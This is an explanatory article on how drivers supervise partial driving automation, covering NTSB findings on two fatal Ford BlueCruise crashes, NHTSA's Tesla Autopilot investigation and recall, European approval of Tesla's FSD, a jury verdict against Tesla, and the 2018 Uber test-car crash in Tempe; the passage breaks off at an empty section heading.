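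BlueCruise also has a hands-on mode, in which the car measures the small forces that hands put on the steering wheel and warns the driver after 15 seconds without any. Several carmakers once relied on that measurement alone, although it doesn't show where the driver is looking. The NTSB considers Ford's camera an improvement. But the camera system in these cars could detect only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness, and any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds reset its 5-second timer.

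### Thirty seconds in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. Police at the scene found no sign that he had been drinking. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the middle lane ahead of him. The NTSB could not determine why it had stopped, but the Honda's driver, who died in the crash, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

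The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). One recorder in the car logged the camera system's alerts, and another logged the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second, but only for the last 5 seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 970 m | Gets an alert for looking away |
| 8 s | 270 m | Gets a second alert |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | Looks at the central screen |
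| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | Looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | Looks at the central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | Looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | Looks at the central screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | 7 to 0 m | Looks at the road |

Each alert meant that he had looked away for at least 5 seconds and possibly 8, because the recorder did not distinguish between the two points at which the first chime can sound. Adding the 4 seconds at the end, the NTSB calculated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. (The first of these spells came mostly before the half-minute began, so the period is really closer to 35 seconds.)

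He had time to avoid the crash. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, away. To stop from this speed under hard braking, a car needs the distance it would otherwise cover in 2.1 seconds, so a driver watching the road had almost 10 seconds to respond and still stop. A woman driving ahead of him, in a car without cruise control, had come upon the same Honda and changed lanes.

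The driver still had nearly 6 seconds to respond when the second alert came. He must have looked up, because the alert stopped, but within 3 seconds he was looking at the screen again. His next look at the road ended 3.2 seconds before impact, when he could still have stopped if he had reacted in about a second. By the time he looked at the road again, he could no longer stop, though he might have steered round the Honda or hit it more slowly. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

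Glances of 0.4 seconds may be too short for a driver to recognise an unexpected hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, *Taking Prevalence Effects on the Road* (2022), in which people watched very short clips of traffic. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. A stationary car is probably harder to recognise as a hazard, since at first it looks much like a moving one.

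However, 0.4 seconds was enough to reset the timer. His last three looks at the screen each lasted at most 1.6 seconds, so the count never came near 5. All three would also have met NHTSA's guideline for in-car screens, which recommends at most 2 seconds for a single look. He looked away from the road for 80% of the final 5 seconds, but the system gave no alert and recorded him as attentive with medium to high confidence.

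### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving a Mach-E through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius, killing both men, who were out of their cars or getting out.

The NTSB identified several causes that may have made one another worse. It estimated from a hospital test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. She had also used cannabis, though the blood test could not show how recently. A driver camera image from 2 seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators never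 had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

She was also driving 27 mph over the 45 mph roadworks limit. On that curve, a driver could see the Elantra from about 160 metres away. At her approach speed of 71 mph, that left about 3.1 seconds to respond and still stop, compared with 6.7 seconds at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her swerved round the Elantra shortly before the crash and may have hidden it until then.

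Ford's cars have an optional cruise control that reads speed limits and adjusts to them, but BlueCruise works without it. The NTSB inferred that this feature was off because the car was going faster than the feature's maximum of 20 mph over the limit. Switching it on might have made little difference, since the driver could still have set it to 65 mph and gained only about 0.6 seconds.

The camera system alerted the driver once for looking away, 26 seconds before impact, and recorded her eyes back on the road 3 seconds later. It then rated her attentive with high confidence until the crash. Investigators who tested a car of the same model found that the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or only in its direction. A shorter time limit on looking away would not have helped here, because the system detected no further glances away from the road.

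The NTSB concluded that both drivers relied too much on the automation. It never interviewed either of them, and inferred this from their behavior and, in San Antonio, from the driver's familiarity with the system. The inference is reasonable, but people also crash cars without automation while reading a map, using a phone or driving drunk. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still awaiting a trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday.

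### Why the cars did not brake

The Mach-E had other systems that might have prevented the crashes. Adaptive cruise control slows the car for traffic, forward collision warning alerts the driver to a hazard, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does not. The crash conditions probably exceeded the limits of all three systems.

Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph unless the sensors had detected them moving. Radar can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stationary car, and this is more likely at greater distances. A car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind. The owner's manual warned that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

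Emergency braking could in principle work at any speed, but only if the camera and radar together detected a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia the system first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest confidence score. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to recognise a stationary car at night at such speeds.

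The tests used at the time would not have revealed the problem. NHTSA and the IIHS tested emergency braking towards a stationary vehicle at up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP did so at up to 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of these tests.

A new US standard, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires automatic braking to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds up to 90 mph, the brakes must at least come on. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the same distance as a compliant car would have to at 62 mph. In one study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is 76% for an impact at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

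In 2024, the driver's attention was the main protection against hitting a stationary car at motorway speed, and the camera was meant to keep the driver attentive.

### Counting looks away

A better monitor would add up the time a driver spends looking away. Researchers have found that a driver's pattern of glances over a longer period, including how often and how long they look back at the road, is a more accurate sign of disengagement than the length of any single glance. The Volvo researchers' algorithm used the same idea.

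Euro NCAP already expects this from carmakers that want its top safety rating. The table compares the NTSB's summary of Euro NCAP's criteria with the system in the two Fords.

| What the system checks | 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at a total of 10 s in any 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
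| Phone use | Not detected | Detected |

Under the 3-second rule, the San Antonio driver would have received his last long-look alert 10 to 13 seconds before impact instead of 8. The 10-second total might have triggered another alert, depending on where he looked between 8 and 5 seconds before impact, which the detailed gaze record does not cover. If he looked at the road for 2 seconds in that time, the total would have reset and been only 4 seconds when he hit the Honda. If he did not, it might have reached 10 seconds shortly before the crash, perhaps too late to help.

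Even the stricter rule allows a good deal of inattention. Somebody who repeatedly looks at a screen for 1.6 seconds and the road for 0.4, as this driver did near the end, takes about 12 seconds to accumulate 10 seconds of looking away, and at his speed would travel 400 metres in that time. A driver who looks away slightly less than a third of the time never reaches the 10-second total. Carmakers could lower the threshold, but drivers also have to check mirrors, instruments and the next lane, and they may learn to ignore the warnings if they often get them for doing so.

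The NTSB recommended that Ford design its new cars to add up drivers' short glances away from the road, distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the same direction, and time alerts to keep periods of looking away as short as possible. It asked NHTSA to require the same of all new cars with Level 2 automation. Detecting drunk drivers requires more than these changes. Congress set a deadline of November 2024 for a rule on technology to prevent impaired driving, but NHTSA was still analysing public comments when the NTSB reported in March 2026.

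### Rules and ratings

European carmakers have to meet legal requirements for monitoring drivers. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, sets conditions for approving Level 2 systems (officially "driver control assistance systems"). A carmaker has to show that the car monitors whether the driver is engaged and gives stronger warnings if the driver does not respond. The regulation binds countries that choose to apply it under a UN agreement on vehicle approval. The United States is not a party to that agreement, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles.

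The European Union also requires cars, with or without automation, to have a system that follows the driver's gaze and warns the driver when it detects distraction. The system has to work in manual driving as well as with partial automation. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to every new car since July 2026.

Carmakers do not have to meet the criteria for safety ratings, but those that want to advertise a top score have a strong reason to do so. Euro NCAP includes driver monitoring in its overall safety rating. The IIHS rates partial automation separately, under a protocol published in March 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-shaped object, and whether testers can fool its check for hands on the wheel.

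According to the NTSB, both the IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against other companies' systems, but a good rating may mean only that a system is better than its rivals. The two organisations also disagreed about some of the same vehicles, presumably because there is no agreed standard for what a driver-monitoring system should achieve.

The United States has no such legal standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA continued its research and presented early results in November 2025, but told the NTSB that SAE International had shown no interest in taking part. The NTSB closed its request to SAE International in 2026, noting that the organization had never replied.

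### How people behave on ordinary roads

Studies of people using Level 2 systems in everyday driving can show how often drivers look away, which two crashes cannot. The NTSB's review of these studies supports its view that inattention is common. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more with the automation on than when driving manually. *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) and *Visual Attention and Steering Wheel Control* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) found that drivers' average and longest looks away from the road were longer with the automation on.

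It is unclear whether the automation causes the inattention. People may switch it on where the road is easy, and they might reach for a phone there anyway. An interview study of Tesla owners that the NTSB cites found that drivers disengage more in situations they consider less risky. But a later trial by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) compared generations of automation from the same carmaker and found that drivers did considerably more non-driving activities with the newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption. That fits Bainbridge's argument that people watch a machine less closely as it improves, though drivers may also have used the two systems in different ways.

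Longer glances away from the road are dangerous partly because drivers respond more slowly when they look back. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), *In-Vehicle Glance Duration*, a hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead just after drivers had returned their eyes to the road. Drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond and never crashed, while those who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds and sometimes crashed. They were all driving manually, so they lost no time deciding whether the car would respond to the hazard itself.

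Partial automation may prevent some crashes even if it makes drivers less attentive. In the IIHS study *Convenience or Safety System?*, Cicchino (2024) compared crash rates for Nissans and BMWs with partial automation and similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, and found that partial automation did not reduce crashes. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise went on sale, so newer systems could be better or worse. Still, the result gives little support to the claim that steering assistance prevents enough crashes to offset the inattention it causes.

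### Whether alerts change behaviour

Alerts get people to look up, as they did in the Volvo experiments, and both Ford drivers responded to theirs. Earlier in the San Antonio trip, the car twice alerted the driver to put his hands on the wheel, and he did so within 2 seconds each time.

Getting people to stay attentive is harder. The San Antonio driver looked back at his screen within 3 seconds of an alert, and the Philadelphia driver failed to respond to a stationary car less than half a minute after an alert. In *Finding Windows of Opportunity*, a study of everyday driving by Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), people using a hands-on system got a first warning for having their hands off the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, according to the NTSB. At 70 mph, that is about one every 3 minutes. Warnings this frequent suggest that many drivers touched the wheel in response and then let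 go again.

After repeated alerts, a system could impose a longer-lasting penalty, such as switching off hands-free driving for the rest of the trip. This might influence drivers who want to keep the feature, but it would have less effect on someone too drunk to care about losing it. The NTSB favours designs that keep drivers involved, such as shared steering, because directives and warnings have had limited effect.

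### Ford's answer

Ford's spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. The statement is consistent with the NTSB's findings, but a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds can work as designed and still fail to detect a driver who is mostly reading a map. Because the crashes could happen without a fault, they fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262.

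While Ford was developing BlueCruise in 2018 and 2019, its own research showed that some drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings to take over, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that in an early trial with General Motors' rival system, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could steer itself if the lane markings disappeared.

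Ford says it improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before the launch and has seen no sign of confusion since. Clearer displays may well have helped people who did not know what the system was doing, but are unlikely to have helped the San Antonio driver, who knew BlueCruise well enough that the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a cause.

The company also told The Wall Street Journal that its technology is safer than driving unassisted if drivers pay attention. But the field studies suggest that people pay less attention when they use such technology, so a fair comparison would include the drivers who look away.

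Ford's mileage does not provide that comparison either. *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that drivers had covered a billion miles hands-free by the autumn of 2026. All of those miles were on mapped motorways, which are safer than most roads, and the number of crashes over them is unknown. Ford reported 35 crashes involving its Level 2 systems to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025, three of them fatal. But it learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks late, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month late, when the NTSB called. The data its cars sent to the company did not include whether an airbag had deployed.

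### What the US regulator has done

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of BlueCruise on 25 April 2024. In January 2025 it moved to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. NHTSA's summary of that analysis listed four crashes and three deaths. NHTSA (2025) wrote to Ford on 18 June asking for more information about the system. According to Jacobs, Ford replied that its safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents came from inattention or misuse. Of about 2,000 reports from drivers, Ford counted roughly three dozen that involved a crash, nine of them in hands-free mode.

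The NTSB (2026) sent its findings and recommendations to the US Transportation Secretary on 14 April, but it cannot enforce them. Besides better monitoring, it wants federal guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what the sensors can handle. It asked Ford to stop drivers from switching off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on, and to cap how far the car can exceed the speed limit.

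It also asked NHTSA to make carmakers record what the automation and the driver were doing before a crash. NHTSA had planned to start work on such a rule but dropped the plan in 2025. The EU already requires 30 seconds of data on safety systems. Ford voluntarily recorded some data on the automation and the driver, but one recorder in the San Antonio car saved nothing from the crash, and the recorder in Philadelphia kept only the last 2 seconds of data on what the car had detected. Investigators needed Ford's help to read either car's data and establish that BlueCruise was on.

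## Tesla Autopilot: crash records, a recall and a jury verdict

The two BlueCruise crashes show how supervision can fail, but their drivers may not be typical. The largest set of crash records on supervised driving concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic ahead. In investigation EA22-002, which closed on 25 April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on.

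### What the drivers could have seen

Investigators studied 446 of the 956 crashes in detail, using event recorders, data logs and video from the cars' cameras, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). For the other 510, which Tesla and others reported between August 2022 and August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts. They set aside 489 of the 956, mostly because the records had too little information, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. The remaining 467 were of three types.

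| Type of crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The frontal collisions caused all 14 deaths. For 109 of these collisions, investigators could determine how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before impact.

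| Time in view | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A driver travelling at 120 km/h who sees a hazard 5 seconds ahead has 2.9 seconds to respond and still stop. The attentive drivers in the BMW study reacted in about half that time or less, so in more than half of these crashes a driver who was watching the road would probably have had time to stop. Nobody can stop from that speed in 2 seconds, but NHTSA points out that prompt braking would still have made the crash less severe.

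In 82% of the 135 crashes where investigators could determine how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. In 78%, the driver steered that late or not at all. Hard braking slows a car by about 29 km/h each second, so a driver who brakes in the last second still hits the obstacle at close to full speed.

NHTSA reconstructed a 2016 crash and found that a lorry should have been visible to the driver of a Model S for at least seven seconds before impact. The driver did not brake or steer, and had last touched the controls less than two minutes earlier, to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph.

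Many of these drivers were doing what the car required. NHTSA found that drivers had crashed while meeting Tesla's own criteria for being engaged. Fortune (2022) reported on 16 early cases, and in many of them the driver's hands were on the wheel, as in several of the Volvo test-track crashes. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late to serve as a useful warning.

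The 111 accidental switch-offs have more to do with the controls. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after Autosteer switched off. Rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically.

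In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on drivers and the confidence they gained from a system that did a great deal and was easy to switch on. It called Tesla an industry outlier for this. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals prefer words such as "assist".

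### What crash records leave out

NHTSA's 211 frontal collisions show that some drivers missed chances to intervene, but they cannot determine a controllability rating because the records leave out the hazards that drivers avoided. The same 211 collisions would mean a rating of C3 if drivers had faced 422 such hazards and avoided half of them, but C1 if they had faced 21,100 and avoided 99%.

The count of crashes is incomplete. Tesla learns of most crashes over a mobile connection, and usually only when an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA calculates that airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police report. Poor coverage or a broken antenna can also stop the message, and NHTSA found that Tesla's data link had missed some crashes in which Autopilot was on. But most rivals learn of crashes mainly from customers' claims, so simply comparing the number of reports would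 be unfair to Tesla. NHTSA says it did not rely on such a comparison, and that the data link does not explain the whole difference between Tesla and its rivals.

An investigator who already knows where the hazard was may also overestimate how easy it was to notice, especially if it was a stationary car. This is a reasonable concern for crashes near the 5-second cutoff, but a much weaker one for the 19 where the hazard was visible for 10 seconds or more.

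### The recall

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 of its US cars with Autopilot. Its filing accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a set of five software changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from motorways
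- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- an optional setting in which a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so that the car slows noticeably

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is less clear whether the update works. NHTSA opened an inquiry into its effectiveness on the day it closed the main investigation, and NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) already listed 20 crashes involving updated cars. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental switch-off.

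When NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in existing cars, and a driver who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving.

A rough comparison is more favorable to Tesla. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the three types, or about 18 a month. The 20 crashes came in the four and a half months after the recall, or fewer than 5 a month. But the second count was preliminary, some cars did not yet have the update, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles the updated cars had covered. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a proper comparison. By early December 2026, the agency had apparently not published a conclusion.

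### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

The recall inquiry excludes Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles turns and junctions on city streets. Despite the name, it is a Level 2 system. (Tesla's driverless taxis, which have remote operators, are a separate service.)

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's "self-driving" feature in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nine crashes were under review by spring 2026. NHTSA (2026) moved to an engineering analysis in March 2026, after finding that the system failed to recognise that its cameras had poor visibility, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. The system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

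These hazards are of the kind ISO 21448 covers, which arise without a fault in the system. A driver can see that the sun is low but has no direct way of knowing that the car has stopped detecting the vehicle in front. The only safe response is to assume on every such drive that the system might fail to detect it, which is hard to keep up after months of the system working.

Outsiders can learn little more from the files. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation were fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also found details redacted in federal crash reports. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash, and readers cannot judge whether it did without the redacted details.

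Europe, unlike the United States, requires approval before sale. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026 after 18 months of testing. Drivers may let go of the wheel, but a cabin camera checks them and they remain legally responsible, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after objections from Germany's transport ministry.

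Speeding caused a longer argument. Drivers could set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and Sweden's transport administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed the feature. Tesla kept it but cut the maximum to 10%, and RDW approved the change in November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Besides its legal significance, the lower maximum gives a supervising driver more time to respond. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a driver who first sees an obstacle 60 metres ahead has 1.6 seconds to start braking and stop in time if the car is travelling at 75 km/h, and 3.0 seconds if it is travelling at 55 km/h.

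Twelve EU countries, including the Netherlands, now allow the system. A committee of member states will discuss, and may vote on, EU-wide approval on 15 December 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), approval needs 15 of the 27 countries, together representing 65% of the population, and the twelve represent 28.6%. Adding France and Germany, whose transport minister supports approval, would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, still short of both thresholds. TechCentral.ie reports that France will not authorise the system as it stands, while Tesla Mag says that the government has not announced a position. If the EU rejects the system, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it.

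RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without "any relevant incidents". Even if that means there were no crashes at all, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, by a rule of thumb for small samples. Ordinary drivers have fatal crashes much less often than that, so almost nothing can be inferred about deaths. The cars also averaged only about 600 kilometres each, so their owners had little time to become complacent.

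### A driver, a phone and a jury

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% with McGee. Tesla was to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). If the $43 million is Tesla's one-third share of the victims' losses, the jury valued those losses at about $130 million.

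Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash, not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). In a statement after the verdict, the company said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had a false idea of how safe it was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

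A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama say that such large awards discourage useful inventions. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers responds that these awards encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

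If the court upholds the verdict, the attorneys general also want it to use a Florida law to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be $129 million, which would cut the punitive award by $71 million. If it counts the full $130 million, the limit would be $390 million and the award would stand.

Neither side defends what McGee did, but they disagree about whether Tesla had a duty to expect it. Safety engineering practice supports the plaintiffs, since ISO 26262 requires engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and NHTSA used nearly the same words about Autopilot. The recall tightened attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs, but it came more than four years after the car ran through a traffic light and a stop sign. Tesla's best argument is that McGee was pressing the accelerator.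 A driver who does that has taken over part of the driving, so it is harder to argue that he was relying on the car to stop.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person who is blamed for a system they barely controlled to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

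One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when a valve received the command to close, and operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to do so with unreliable instruments. Public accounts of both accidents focused on human error.

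The idea fits some of the Autopilot crashes in NHTSA's records much better than others. Drivers who switched off Autosteer without realising it had a few seconds to discover that nobody was steering, and calling them careless overlooks the design that put them in that position. The idea also fits the eight frontal collisions in which the hazard was in view for less than 2 seconds. It fits McGee poorly, because he chose to look away from the road.

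The hard cases lie between these, with drivers who are more or less watching and expect the car to act. They have physical control, since they can reach the brake. But the Volvo experiments suggest that a long, smooth ride makes people slower to brake, and a court that asks only whether the driver could have braked will miss this.

The Tesla verdict only partly follows Elish's pattern. The jury assigned most of the blame to the driver, McGee, but ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, while McGee's nominal share of the losses was about $87 million. Criminal cases fit the pattern more closely because prosecutors can usually charge only the driver, as with the Ford driver in Philadelphia.

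Tesla argues that drivers have accepted responsibility for supervising the system. Owners are told that it needs constant supervision, they agree, and they can brake or steer at any moment. On this view, a driver who reaches for a phone is as responsible as one who does so while using ordinary cruise control. The agreement is a good reason to hold drivers responsible for looking away, but it is weaker evidence that they will be able to supervise the system as agreed, since some of Volvo's drivers crashed even after explicit training.

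### Miles per crash

Tesla also argues that people who supervise Autopilot crash less often than people who drive without it. In its *Vehicle Safety Report* for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per roughly 6.4 million miles with Autopilot and one per just under 1 million miles in Teslas driven without it. The Autopilot figure includes crashes in which the system switched off up to 5 seconds before impact, so switching off just before a crash does not remove it from the count.

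But drivers use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it. Suppose that Teslas crash once every 4 million miles on motorways and once every 0.8 million miles elsewhere, and that Autopilot has no effect on either rate. These rates and the shares of motorway driving below are invented.

| | Miles on motorways | Crashes per million miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
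| Autopilot on | 90% | 0.35 | 2.9 million |
| Autopilot off | 30% | 0.95 | 1.1 million |

Road type alone could make Autopilot appear 2.7 times as safe as driving without it, even if it had no effect. The gap Tesla reports is more than twice as large, so road type may not explain all of it. But drivers also tend to take over in heavy rain, roadworks and confusing traffic, so some of the most dangerous miles count as driving without Autopilot, even on the same motorway.

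The mix of drivers also affects the comparison, because people who use Autopilot heavily may be older or more cautious than other Tesla owners, or commute on easier roads. Comparisons with national figures are worse, because they set fairly new cars against much older ones and can also mix different kinds of crash. Tesla counts mainly crashes in which an airbag or similar device deploys. If its airbags deploy as often as other cars' do, comparing its figure with all police-reported crashes makes Tesla look more than five times safer than it is.

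Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the driver and the system together. When a driver brakes for something Autopilot missed, the mile counts as a safe one with Autopilot on. That is a fair way to judge the product as people use it, but it cannot show how good the automation is by itself or how long drivers will keep catching its mistakes. The IIHS study that found no reduction in crashes compared similar cars, which avoided some of the problems with mileage, but it did not include Teslas.

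## Uber's test car in Tempe: a paid safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Unlike the private motorists in the Autopilot crashes, whom nobody had trained or supervised, a safety driver is trained and paid for the job and can be fired for using a phone.

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system it was developing, which steered, braked and accelerated without help on mapped routes. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had completed this route 73 times with the system on. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane stretch of road, away from any crossing.

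### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the driver.

| Time before impact | System | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 s | Classes her as an unknown object that is standing still | |
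| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | |
| 2.6 s | Classes her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 s | Classes her as unknown and plans to steer round her | |
| 1.2 s | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | |
| 1 s | | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | |
| 0.02 s | | Steers left |
| 0.7 s after | | Brakes |

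The car was travelling at 44 mph when it detected Herzberg and 39 mph when it hit her. It had slowed only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. It therefore did not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's path.

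The delay before braking was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system held off braking for one second in case the alarm was false or the safety driver took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

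By a rough calculation, the car was 22 metres from Herzberg when it detected the emergency. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so even without the one-second delay it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The delay therefore did less harm than the four seconds in which the system tracked her without predicting where she was going.

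### What a watchful driver could have done

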